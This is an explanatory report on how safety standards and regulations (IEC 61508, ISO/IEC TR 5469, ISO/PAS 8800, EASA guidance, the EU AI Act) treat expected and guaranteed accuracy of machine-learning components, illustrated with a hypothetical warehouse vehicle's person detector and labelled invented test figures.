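# Expected and guaranteed accuracy of machine-learning components in safety standards

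## Two accuracy figures and the scope they refer to

A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Manufacturers now build such components into machines that can injure people, such as cars that use a camera to recognise pedestrians. Anyone judging whether such a machine is safe enough needs to know how often the component gives the right output, which can be stated as expected accuracy or guaranteed accuracy. Expected accuracy is the share of correct outputs averaged over the mix of situations in typical operation. Guaranteed accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy that someone claims for a stated usage scope and backs with a statistical bound or a proof. The usage scope is the set of conditions (environment, inputs, task, users) for which the claim holds. Engineers in road and air transport call it the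 operational design domain (ODD).

A component's expected and guaranteed accuracy can differ widely. In a hypothetical warehouse, a driverless vehicle carries pallets, and its controller applies the brakes when a trained model (the person detector) reports a person in the image from the forward-facing camera. Over a year of ordinary work, the detector may find nearly everyone, even though nobody can justify a guaranteed minimum for people crouching behind a pallet. A guaranteed minimum that covers only well-lit aisles is of little use to a buyer whose vehicles spend half the night in a dim loading bay.

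### Safety functions and integrity levels

The vocabulary for judging such a machine comes from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's base standard, IEC 61508. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor with a sensor that cuts the current before the windings overheat. Insulation that withstands the same heat also protects against the hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to an input.

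A safety function keeps a hazard's risk at a tolerable level. The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover: when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. This requirement comes from a hazard analysis and specifies what the function does. A separate risk assessment determines how likely the function must be to work, based on how severe the injury would be and how often people lift the cover. For the warehouse vehicle, the safety function is to stop for a person.

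A dangerous failure stops the safety function from acting when it is needed; *Dangerous failure*, a glossary entry from the certification company exida, has nearly the same wording. Missing a person in the vehicle's path is a dangerous failure. If the vehicle brakes for a shadow, nobody gets hurt, though Rausand's lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, also list the absence of such spurious activation as a main requirement. According to *Safe vs Dangerous*, a blog post by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 changed the definition so that a failure that only makes correct operation less likely can also count as dangerous. The post's example is a gas sensor that reads one percentage point too low. On that reading, a smeared lens that makes misses somewhat more frequent would also count, even on a day when the vehicle stops for everyone.

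Safety integrity is the probability that a safety function works when it should, and a safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades that set how reliable the function must be. IEC (2022) gives a range of risk reduction for each grade. A SIL 1 function makes the harmful event between 10 and 100 times rarer, SIL 2 up to 1,000 times, SIL 3 up to 10,000 times and SIL 4 up to 100,000 times. Suppose an unprotected hazard kills one person about every 10 years. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80 lowers this to about one death every 800 years, which is within the SIL 1 range.

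The grade applies to the whole safety function. In the blade example, this includes the interlock, circuit, motor and brake, and in the vehicle example, it includes the camera, detector, controller and brakes. A detector's accuracy therefore contributes to the function's integrity but does not determine it alone. The published second edition of IEC 61508 does not treat trained models separately. A draft of its part on definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for classes of artificial-intelligence software, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the date for the third edition.

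### A component without a complete specification

For ordinary safety software, engineers write a specification of what the program must do and then check the program against it. The specification also makes unit tests and modular design possible, according to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026). The specification for the blade guard is one sentence long, but nobody has written an equivalent sentence for a person detector.

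Instead of a formal specification, the developers have a collection of labelled pictures. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), treats the choice of training data as the replacement for that specification. The developers lose traceability as a result. In ordinary software, an inspector can trace a line of the specification to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it, but a training set contains no such lines. If the developers add pictures of crouching people to reduce one risk, they cannot be certain how the pictures changed the model, and the same pictures may make it handle another risk worse.

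*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines the same problem in the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which assumes that component behaviour is fully specified. The paper grants that "identify pedestrians" is a clear requirement and that engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian. They can also write partial specifications, for instance that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, to filter out false detections. But it may be impossible in principle to write a rule that decides, for every possible image, whether it shows a pedestrian, because human categories of this kind depend partly on examples. This would explain why people use machine learning for the task, since a conventional program would do if somebody could write the rule.

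More data narrows the gap but does not close it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle with a camera and a laser scanner. Nobody can collect every image in combination with every scan, so a specification by data is always incomplete. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples produces a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms have difficulty satisfying this assumption.

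Specifications are a weak point even without machine learning. In a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which IEC cites in its 2022 overview, specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases, well ahead of any other life-cycle phase. The sample is small, but it suggests caution about a component that never had a full specification.

One way around the problem is to write a substitute specification after training. Researchers build a "perception contract", a simpler description whose range of outputs should contain whatever the real perception module produces in some part of its environment. They can then use the contract to prove properties of the whole system, such as that a car stays in its lane. Whether the real module satisfies the contract must be checked separately. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes doing this empirically, on input-output data,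 so the proof about the car still depends on a measurement of the component.

### Which errors "accuracy" counts

To measure accuracy, testers run the component on cases whose correct answers people have already determined, and count the correct outputs. In everyday machine learning, accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. That figure can be badly misleading for a safety function. Most pictures from a warehouse camera show an empty aisle, so a detector that never reported a person would be right about most pictures while missing every person.

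"Accuracy" here therefore means one minus the rate of whichever error matters to safety. For the warehouse vehicle, that error is a missed detection, so the detector's accuracy is the share of encounters with a person in which it detects the person. False alarms need a separate figure, because if the detector reported a person in every picture, it would miss nobody but the vehicle would never move. For a model that estimates distance, the dangerous error might instead be an overestimate of more than a certain number of centimetres.

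Even the right error count is only part of the evidence. The Bureau of Indian Standards text cautions that better accuracy suggests better quality but is not generally enough to ensure the required safety properties. It adds that any metric leaves out information, which can hide a safety problem.

### Expected accuracy

An average needs weights, and for expected accuracy the weights come from the operational profile. This is a notion from software engineering for how often each kind of situation occurs in use, expressed as a probability distribution. Write Op(x) for the probability that the next input is x, and let c(x) be 1 if the component's output for x is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

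expected accuracy = Σ Op(x) · c(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contains the same sum for the wrong outputs, which is one minus expected accuracy, and equates it with the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in IEC 61508. A "demand" is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. The probability of failure on demand is then the share of demands on which the component would fail in an endless series of independently selected ones.

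This link between the two fields is useful, but it is valid only if x is a demand on the safety function and the error is dangerous. For the vehicle, x must be an encounter with a person, and the error must be a failure to detect that person. An error rate per camera picture that includes pictures of empty aisles cannot be interpreted this way. The brakes can also fail, so the detector's error rate covers only the detector's contribution to failures of the safety function.

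The formula also shows that expected accuracy depends on both the component and the profile. If the owner moves the vehicle to a warehouse with more dim corners, its expected accuracy changes even though the model stays the same. The average over a test set therefore estimates expected accuracy only if the test set represents the profile, an assumption that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) makes explicit. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, criticise methods that search for inputs on which a model fails but ignore the profile, because testers are then likely to spend their budget on inputs that are unrealistic or rarely occur.

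Average accuracy can hide poor performance in rare situations because they get small weights. According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error by accepting worse performance on rare cases in exchange for better performance on common ones. Salay and colleagues add that the safety-critical cases are often the rarer ones. The usual remedy is to report accuracy separately for slices, which are defined parts of the usage scope, such as crouching persons. If the slices cover the whole scope without overlapping, accuracy over the scope is the mean of the slice accuracies, each weighted by how often the slice occurs. Even if a component fails every time in a slice that makes up one encounter in a hundred, that mean falls by at most one percentage point.

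### Three senses of "guaranteed"

Engineers and researchers use "guaranteed" for three claims of very different strength, so a guaranteed figure means little unless the reader knows which one is meant.

An average bound is a lower limit on accuracy averaged over the usage scope, at a stated confidence level. The tester draws a sample of situations from the scope, counts errors and computes a limit that allows for sampling error. The confidence level is the long-run share of bounds computed this way that are true. With a 95% method, about one limit in twenty may be too high, and there is no way to tell which from the calculation. An average bound can also hold when accuracy is poor in a small part of the scope. It does not guarantee the accuracy in any particular month either, since Salay and colleagues remark that even a perfectly known error rate may differ from what a system experiences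 over a finite number of inputs.

A slice bound is a stronger claim because it sets a minimum accuracy for every named slice of the scope. If the slices together cover the scope and all the minimums are true, accuracy over the scope cannot fall below the lowest of them, however the mix of slices changes. The claim also takes more work to support, because every slice needs enough test cases of its own, and cases with crouching people are harder to collect than cases with upright people. Accuracy on a slice that nobody named may still be below the lowest minimum.

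A pointwise proof establishes that the output is correct for every input in a region. It involves no sampling, so the result has no confidence level, and accuracy inside the region is 100% regardless of the operational profile (how often each input occurs). Existing methods can certify, for example, that a classifier's output stays the same when the pixels of a given picture change by less than a fixed amount. The National Academies calls the classes of change these methods can handle highly restrictive and says the methods cannot scale to large, deep networks. "All pictures of a person in a well-lit aisle" is a much broader region, and without a written specification nobody can state it in a form that a proof could use. If the proven region contains a known share of the inputs that occur in the wider scope, accuracy in that scope is at least that share. But someone has to estimate the share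 from data, so the resulting figure has a confidence level.

Each claim needs its scope defined somewhat differently. The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows developers to define the operational domain either as a space of input data or as a profile of real-world usage. A pointwise proof needs only a set of inputs. An average bound also needs the usage profile, because an average over well-lit aisles depends on who walks there and how often. A slice bound doesn't require knowing how often each slice occurs, but it still requires the mix of situations within each slice.

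### The warehouse detector in numbers

Suppose the makers of the warehouse vehicle test one fixed version of the detector on 20,000 encounters with a person. The encounters are a representative sample of typical operation, and they are independent, so a miss in one doesn't change the chance of a miss in another. The makers also define a bounded usage scope of good light and little occlusion, meaning that shelves, pallets or other people hide little of the person, and they record whether each encounter fell inside it. All the figures are invented.

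| Test encounters | Number | Persons missed |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 20,000 | 60 |
| Inside the bounded scope (good light, little occlusion) | 12,000 | 6 |
| Outside the bounded scope | 8,000 | 54 |
| Crouching persons inside the bounded scope | 300 | 0 |

The crouching persons are a slice, already included in the 12,000 encounters inside the scope. The row for all encounters can be used to estimate expected accuracy, and the row for the bounded scope can be used to derive an average bound. A slice bound for crouching persons would have to rest on 300 encounters, where the absence of misses is encouraging but may be partly due to the small number. No row can supply a pointwise proof, because even a large count of encounters does not cover images the camera has not yet taken.

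## What safety standards and regulations ask to be stated

No safety standard or regulation appears to define expected accuracy and guaranteed accuracy as a pair. Several documents call for a performance figure, most call for a description of the conditions of use, and a few discuss statistical limits on the error rate, but each uses its own terms. The makers of the warehouse vehicle would have to work out which clauses correspond to expected accuracy and which to guaranteed accuracy.

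Expected and guaranteed accuracy come from different professions. According to the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, machine-learning researchers have generally concentrated on average-case accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems worry about the worst case.

The documents also differ in how binding they are. A regulation is binding, while an international standard contains requirements that a manufacturer can claim to meet. Where agreement is still developing, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC publish technical specifications and publicly available specifications (PAS). They also publish technical reports, which only provide information. Most documents on machine learning in safety functions are of these last three types.

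### Classes and acceptance criteria in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The broadest of these documents is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. It applies to any industry that uses IEC 61508 or the standards derived from it. The report states that, when it was written, mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI and some explicitly prohibited it. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, and it sets no accuracy target.

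TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes the AI's role, from A1, where it can make automated decisions within a safety function, to D, where designers have isolated it so that it has no influence on one. The technology class describes whether known methods are sufficient to show that the component is safe. For Class I, the existing standards are sufficient. For Class II, developers can find additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods, so TR 5469 provides no way to justify using such a component in a safety function. A person detector that triggers the brakes is at level A1, and its makers would have to argue that it belongs in Class II.

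For components that the existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 describes a way to derive acceptance criteria. It divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data (which includes training), and processing new inputs into outputs. At each stage, the developers choose desirable properties, break each property into topics, and select methods for each topic, which lead to criteria they can check. For the warehouse detector, a desirable property at the output stage might be that it operates only in conditions similar to those in its training data. Lighting would be a topic under this property, with measuring the brightness of incoming pictures as a method and a minimum brightness as a criterion.

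Such a criterion can include an accuracy figure but doesn't have to. The Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions "possibly metrics or thresholds", such as limits on estimated uncertainty. The developers also need an overall argument that their criteria agree with a general rule for accepting risk, such as that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, or that a new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. The accuracy the detector needs therefore depends on the risk assessment for the vehicle.

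### Test data derived from hazards

TR 5469 is more specific about test data. Developers first define the operational domain, its name for the usage scope, and draw the boundary as precisely as possible. They then connect the data to the hazard analysis by answering four questions:

- Does the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis? In the warehouse, one such scenario is a person crouching behind a pallet.
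- Does the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk? Pallets have different heights, and people crouch at different distances from the vehicle.
- Is there enough data for each of these situations, and is it diverse enough? Three hundred pictures of the same worker would not be.
- Do the results stay the same under variations that a human would consider irrelevant, such as a slightly different shade of safety vest?

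The amount of test data needed depends partly on the intended probability of risk mitigation, which comes from the hazard analysis. A more demanding target requires more test cases, but TR 5469 gives no formula for how many. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also warns that good data does not guarantee good behaviour, because training may fail to encode what the developers intended.

An annex grades these activities as low-, middle- and high-level requirements. Most of the annex comes from an outside guideline, and the grades match those in the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* of AIST, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. At the low level, developers record the main causes of possible harm and make sure the test data includes some inputs for each major risk factor.

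At the middle level, they aim for pairwise coverage, a method from software testing. Suppose the makers of the warehouse vehicle describe each encounter by ten attributes, such as lighting, posture and distance, with three values each. This gives 59,049 combinations, too many to collect. Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values, such as dim light and a crouching person, occurs in at least one test case. There are 405 such pairs, and a single test case covers 45 of them. This reveals gaps in the test set but does not measure accuracy, because one test case with a crouching person in dim light covers that pair, and one successful detection gives almost no information about the miss rate.

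At the middle level, developers also estimate roughly how often each case occurs, which amounts to a rough operational profile, and check that their data does not deviate from the expected distribution. At the high level, the annex adds numerical or formal analysis of stability, such as the maximum safe radius, which measures how much an input can change before the model's output might change. Such a result is pointwise, meaning it covers only inputs near particular pictures.

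AIST treats safety (or risk avoidance) and AI performance as separate qualities in its guideline, so developers set a required level for each. It also emphasises analysing the environment and assessing risk over the product's whole lifetime. Japanese ministries responsible for industrial safety built on this work in their *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*. They consider, among other uses, a model that predicts pipe wall thickness. An overestimate is the dangerous error because it could hide a pipe that is wearing thin, and an average error that treats over- and underestimates alike would not show how often overestimates occur.

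### Statistical limits without a hard maximum

The clause of TR 5469 on statistical evaluation comes closest to distinguishing expected from guaranteed accuracy. Many trained models always give the same output for the same input, but the possible inputs are so varied that developers typically describe performance statistically. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this yields "no hard upper bound for error rate". For a given input distribution, however, developers can determine a confidence interval on the maximum error, which corresponds to an average bound. The key assumption is that the test data is sufficiently similar to the production data.

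A separate clause on metrics links trust in a metric to the number of test cases behind it and gives 95% as an example confidence level. It also recommends collecting field data to check whether the performance still holds in operation, and considering intervention if the assumptions behind the safety argument are no longer valid.

TR 5469 also advises developers to increase the share of rare but severe events in the input data, so that their frequency reflects the risk instead of the actual probability. This makes a test more sensitive to dangerous errors, but it also moves the average result away from the expected accuracy.

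In the warehouse test, the detector missed 6 of 12,000 persons inside the bounded scope and 54 of 8,000 outside it, for an overall miss rate of 0.3%. If the makers took four fifths of the test encounters from outside the bounded scope because they considered dim and cluttered places riskier, the same miss rates inside and outside would give an overall rate of 0.55%. Only the 0.3% figure estimates expected accuracy, but a buyer who reads "99.45% accurate" on a data sheet cannot tell what mix of situations produced it. If the makers recorded the mix, they can reweight the results to recover the 0.3%.

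### A warehouse robot without an accuracy figure

Another annex to TR 5469 analyzes a machine much like the hypothetical vehicle, an autonomous platform that carries materials around an industrial warehouse. Its cameras send images to a neural network, which produces a depth image containing a distance for each pixel. Other software converts the depth image into a three-dimensional view and checks for a safety violation. If it finds one, the motor receives a command for a protective stop. The annex applies its AI analysis only to the network and the depth image, because existing standards cover the validation of the other parts.

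To show that the network is verifiable, the developers define what counts as a correct output and the range of inputs they will evaluate. They choose performance indicators for pixels, images, sequences of images and the whole data set. They map the measured performance to criteria in existing standards for safety sensors, such as IEC TS 62998-1. They decide before testing begins when verification will be complete. Independent reviewers check the results.

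The choice of indicator matters for safety. A network that gets 99.9% of a million-pixel image right still gets 1,000 pixels wrong, and these could be the pixels that show a distant person. But a network may also fail on one image and recover on the next in time for the vehicle to stop. For the warehouse vehicle, an indicator for sequences of images is therefore closest to the share of encounters in which the detector finds the person.

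The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives no threshold for any of these indicators, but it puts the network in Class II because developers can identify methods for each desirable property. A component could qualify for Class II before anyone has measured how often it misses a person. The class indicates whether a convincing safety argument is possible, and developers still have to supply the argument and its figures.

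### The successor to TR 5469

A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is the planned successor. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing cross-industry functional-safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. Experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety are writing the series. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The German standards body DIN states in its project description that developers are supposed to use Part 1 together with the applicable functional-safety standards. The series will therefore not replace IEC 61508.

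The project began as a single document. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists that version as deleted on 6 May 2024, and Genorma's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* gives the same date for the registration of Part 1. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* reports that Part 3 reached the committee-draft stage and that the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The worked examples, which could show manufacturers what figures an assessor will expect, were therefore still open to change in spring 2026.

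Manufacturers have a practical reason to want such rules. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, thinks that a manufacturer who uses AI in a safety function today would, after an accident, have to justify taking that risk. He suggests that at some point a manufacturer might instead have to explain why it did not use AI that would have prevented the accident.

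A separate planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223, deals with uncertainty quantification in AI systems. It could fill a gap in TR 5469, which mentions confidence levels but does not explain how to calculate them.

### Road vehicles

Car manufacturers use three documents together, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes what each one covers. ISO 26262 covers systematic faults and random hardware faults. ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a system's performance or gaps in its specification that can lead to hazardous behaviour under certain triggering conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI and builds on both.

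The concept of functional insufficiency fits machine learning well. If a car's camera-based detector misses a pedestrian at dusk although nothing has broken, the detector has a performance limitation and the poor light is the triggering condition. To show that the remaining risk is acceptable, developers who follow ISO 21448 set validation targets, for example a distance the vehicle must drive without hazardous behaviour. Such a target applies to the whole vehicle function, so it does not directly give a minimum accuracy for the detector.

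Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers start with a safety assurance argument and a set of AI safety requirements before moving on to data management and model development. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources of these requirements, including the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, definitions of the input space, safety analyses and any functional insufficiencies found during operation.

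The input space definition concerns scope. An accuracy requirement could follow from the safety requirements, but developers have to derive its value for each system. If operation reveals a new weakness, such as with pedestrians carrying umbrellas, the requirements change, and an accuracy figure from before the change may no longer show whether they are met.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for both expected and guaranteed accuracy. The second issue of its concept paper on machine-learning applications, published in 2024, introduces "learning assurance" for the process of training a model. The applicant has to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting system should meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and provide sufficient guarantees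 of generalisation and robustness.

Generalisation is a model's ability to perform as well on new data as on the data used to develop it. One of the paper's objectives is for applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how far a model's true error can exceed its error on a data sample. EASA also commissioned the MLEAP study, which examined whether such bounds work in practice. Applicants also define an operational design domain for the machine-learning component and trace its parameters to the operating conditions of the larger system. Applying this approach to the warehouse vehicle would require replacing "good light" with a range of measurable values.

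The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has begun to draft formal rules on the subject. In November 2025, it published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

In parallel, SAE International and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, are jointly developing a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists it under its earlier name, AS6983, as a standard for developing and approving safety-related aeronautical products that contain AI. It also lists EUROCAE's working group WG-114, whose task is to prepare technical standards for certification. The process standard covers how developers work and leaves the required performance of a particular component to the safety assessment of the aircraft or ground system.

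### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, unlike the standards and guidance. Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", for which the Act sets no number, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

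Annex IV requires the technical documentation to state the system's "overall expected level of accuracy in relation to its intended purpose" and its degrees of accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. The latter are accuracy figures for slices, but the Act defines the slices by who the people are, so crouching people would not obviously count as a group.

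Article 13 adds that the instructions must state the accuracy level that the provider has tested and validated and that users can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The Act includes the specific context and conditions of use in its definition of "intended purpose".

In these provisions, "expected" could mean either a mathematical average or the level that a user may reasonably anticipate. Common practice in machine learning offers limited help with either meaning, because researchers mostly compare models on shared test sets. The provider of a high-risk system has to find out how that system performs in a particular application, where the rest of the system and its surroundings also affect the result.

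The EU AI Act does not explicitly require a guaranteed accuracy figure. The best argument that it does so implicitly is that Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose. A threshold that a system has to pass resembles a minimum accuracy. Article 15 also requires consistent performance, and a provider who declares 99.7% accuracy in the instructions could face complaints if the system never reaches it.

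However, passing a threshold in a test is weaker than a guarantee. Suppose the makers of the warehouse vehicle require a miss rate below 0.5%, and the detector misses 0.3% of people in the test. The detector passes, but the makers have not shown how confident anyone can be that its true miss rate is below 0.5%. The Act specifies no confidence level or method for calculating a bound, and the words "expected" and "appropriate" suggest that its drafters had typical performance in mind. The more natural reading is that providers must state an expected figure and the circumstances that affect it, and that a guaranteed figure is one way to justify the threshold.

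The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to accuracy for use until European standards are available. It names the draft standard prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, as the future basis for evaluating both. Once the EU recognises such a standard as harmonised, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. If the final version of prEN 18229-2 prescribes confidence limits, guaranteed figures could become normal practice even though the Act doesn't mention them.

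Providers also have more time than the original Act gave them. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on continuous compliance, cites the law's publication in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. Whether the high-risk duties cover a particular warehouse vehicle depends on the product legislation that applies to it.

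### Systematic faults or probabilities

Standards writers also disagree about what kind of event a model's error is. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out, from systematic failures. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures, documentation or similar factors. Engineers calculate probabilities for random hardware failures and control systematic failures through development techniques that become stricter as the SIL rises. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic, and IEC 61508-3, the part on software, does not require a failure probability for it.

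A trained detector's misses seem to fit the definition of systematic failures. After training, the same picture produces the same output, so each missed person has a cause in the data, the labels or the model, and the makers have to change one of these to remove it. People who take this view also point out that a probability from a test holds only for the mix of situations in that test. A favourable number could then distract from careless development. Kindermann does not argue against probabilities, but he describes this kind of carelessness in people who put data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely. He wants AI developers to answer questions about requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that their concept is valid. In October 2025, he reported that the group working on TS 22440 was heading in this direction.

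The argument for using a probability is that, even if a model is deterministic, nobody knows which situation it will encounter next. If 3 in 1,000 encounters are of a kind that the detector misses, the chance that it misses the next person is 0.3%. The uncertainty is about which situations will arise in the warehouse, and the operational profile describes how likely each one is.

A second argument is that process controls reveal less about a trained model than about ordinary software. The Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that software testers usually design some tests around the structure of the problem and others around the structure of the program. This is efficient for ordinary software because the two structures correspond to some degree. They do not correspond in most models trained on data, so many existing techniques work poorly or not at all. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*,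 the system-safety researcher Ladkin cites work by a group in Cambridge that trained networks on the same data in different orders and obtained different behaviour. Two equally well-managed projects could therefore produce detectors that miss different people. Testing the installed detector could provide an estimate of how often it fails, which an audit of the project could not.

When programmers find a fault in conventional safety software, they usually correct it. The makers of the warehouse vehicle know that their detector missed 60 people in the test, but retraining it might remove some of these errors and introduce others. They will probably have to accept a certain rate of error when they release the product. Jens Braband and Hendrik Schäbe argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which TR 5469 cites, that many machine-learning models are statistical models,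 and they propose that the errors of such a model should count against the SIL's budget for dangerous random failures.

This proposal would make a large difference to the warehouse vehicle. For safety functions that have to act more than once a year, IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures, and SIL 1, the lowest grade, allows one per 100,000 hours. If the vehicle encounters one person per hour, a detector that misses 0.3% of people fails about once every 333 hours. That is about 300 times the limit, even if the camera, controller and brakes never fail. At the 0.05% miss rate observed inside the bounded scope, the detector fails once every 2,000 hours, still 50 times the limit. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats every encounter as a demand on the safety function, although many people will be standing clear of the vehicle's path. If assessors regard the misses as systematic,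 however, they leave them all out of the calculation, and the hardware figures can meet the SIL 1 limit however often the detector fails.

Existing documents allow both approaches. IEC 61508-3 lists probabilistic testing among its techniques. For AI, under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this includes a target probability, a test set for measuring the actual probability and a systematic specification of that test set. The text's clause on statistical evaluation describes treating the AI system as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. The text also recommends judging risk reduction indirectly, by analysing how developers built the system.

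The two positions are largely compatible, since an error can have a systematic cause and still occur with some probability in operation. The case for stating that probability is stronger for trained models than for conventional software because manufacturers knowingly release trained models with errors. But the probability applies to one trained version and one mix of situations. Without a controlled process, nobody could be sure that the vehicle runs the version the manufacturer tested, or that the test encounters resembled those in the warehouse.

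### The published documents compared

| Document | Typical performance | Guaranteed level | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | No accuracy figure for software | Limits on dangerous failures for the whole safety function, with no failure probability required for software | Conditions of the safety function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (informative) | Metrics chosen by the developers | Confidence interval on the maximum error, with no target value | Operational domain, defined by input data or usage profile |
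| ISO/PAS 8800, used with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | AI safety requirements derived for each system | Validation targets for the vehicle function (ISO 21448) | Input space definition and triggering conditions |
| EASA concept paper (guidance) | Specified level of performance | Quantifiable generalisation bounds | Operational design domain of the machine-learning component |
| AIST guideline | Required level of AI performance | Graded requirements for risk avoidance | Analysis of the environment |
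| EU AI Act (law) | Expected level of accuracy, declared with its metrics | None explicitly, but tests against probabilistic thresholds | Intended purpose, including conditions of use |

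## How the usage scope is defined

Every document in the comparison above calls for some description of the conditions of use, but "good light and little occlusion" would be too vague. Two engineers could disagree about whether an aisle is well lit, and therefore about whether a missed person there counts against the guaranteed accuracy. A manufacturer can tie an accuracy claim to a scope only if others can tell which encounters fall inside it.

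### Parameters, ranges and forbidden combinations

Scopes usually list parameters, such as light level or distance, and give the permitted values for each. Road transport has detailed lists of this kind. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), also known as PAS 1883, sorts the conditions for automated driving into scenery (things that don't move, such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Many entries have units. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, and night means less than 1 lux. A rainfall figure in millimetres per hour must come with the period and area it refers to, because a local burst can be much heavier than the average.

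Separate ranges are not enough when a condition is acceptable only in certain combinations. In one of BSI's examples, the vehicle may use motorways, but not when it is raining. A checklist with one entry per attribute cannot easily express this, so the example also has a textual version with a section for exceptions. PAS 1883 also has a rule for omissions, which requires a developer who permits a broad category to comply with everything in it. If the makers of the warehouse vehicle wrote only "people", they would therefore have to include people who crouch or lie on the floor.

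PAS 1883 informed the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which also specifies how to write the definition, including exclusions, conditional statements and objective boundaries. BSI withdrew the 2020 edition of PAS 1883 in March 2025, and *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying ISO 34503.

ISO distinguishes the ODD, which describes what the product can handle, from the target operational domain, which describes where people will use it. The warehouse vehicle's target domain is the whole building, including the dim loading bay. If the target domain is larger than the ODD, the manufacturer needs other measures to control the risk outside the ODD.

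### From operating conditions to pictures

A camera-based model receives pixels instead of a light level or a distance, so developers have to work out how the operating conditions affect its input. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It starts with six ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation. For example, the aircraft has to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point and descending at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. These ranges and the camera's focal length determine where the runway can appear in the picture and how large it can look.

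A similar calculation works for the warehouse. Suppose the camera's focal length is equivalent to 800 pixels, so that a person's height in the picture is 800 times their real height divided by their distance. At 12 m, a crouching person 0.9 m tall is then 60 pixels high, and a standing person 1.7 m tall is about 113. If the scope extends to 12 m, the test data has to include people who are only 60 pixels high.

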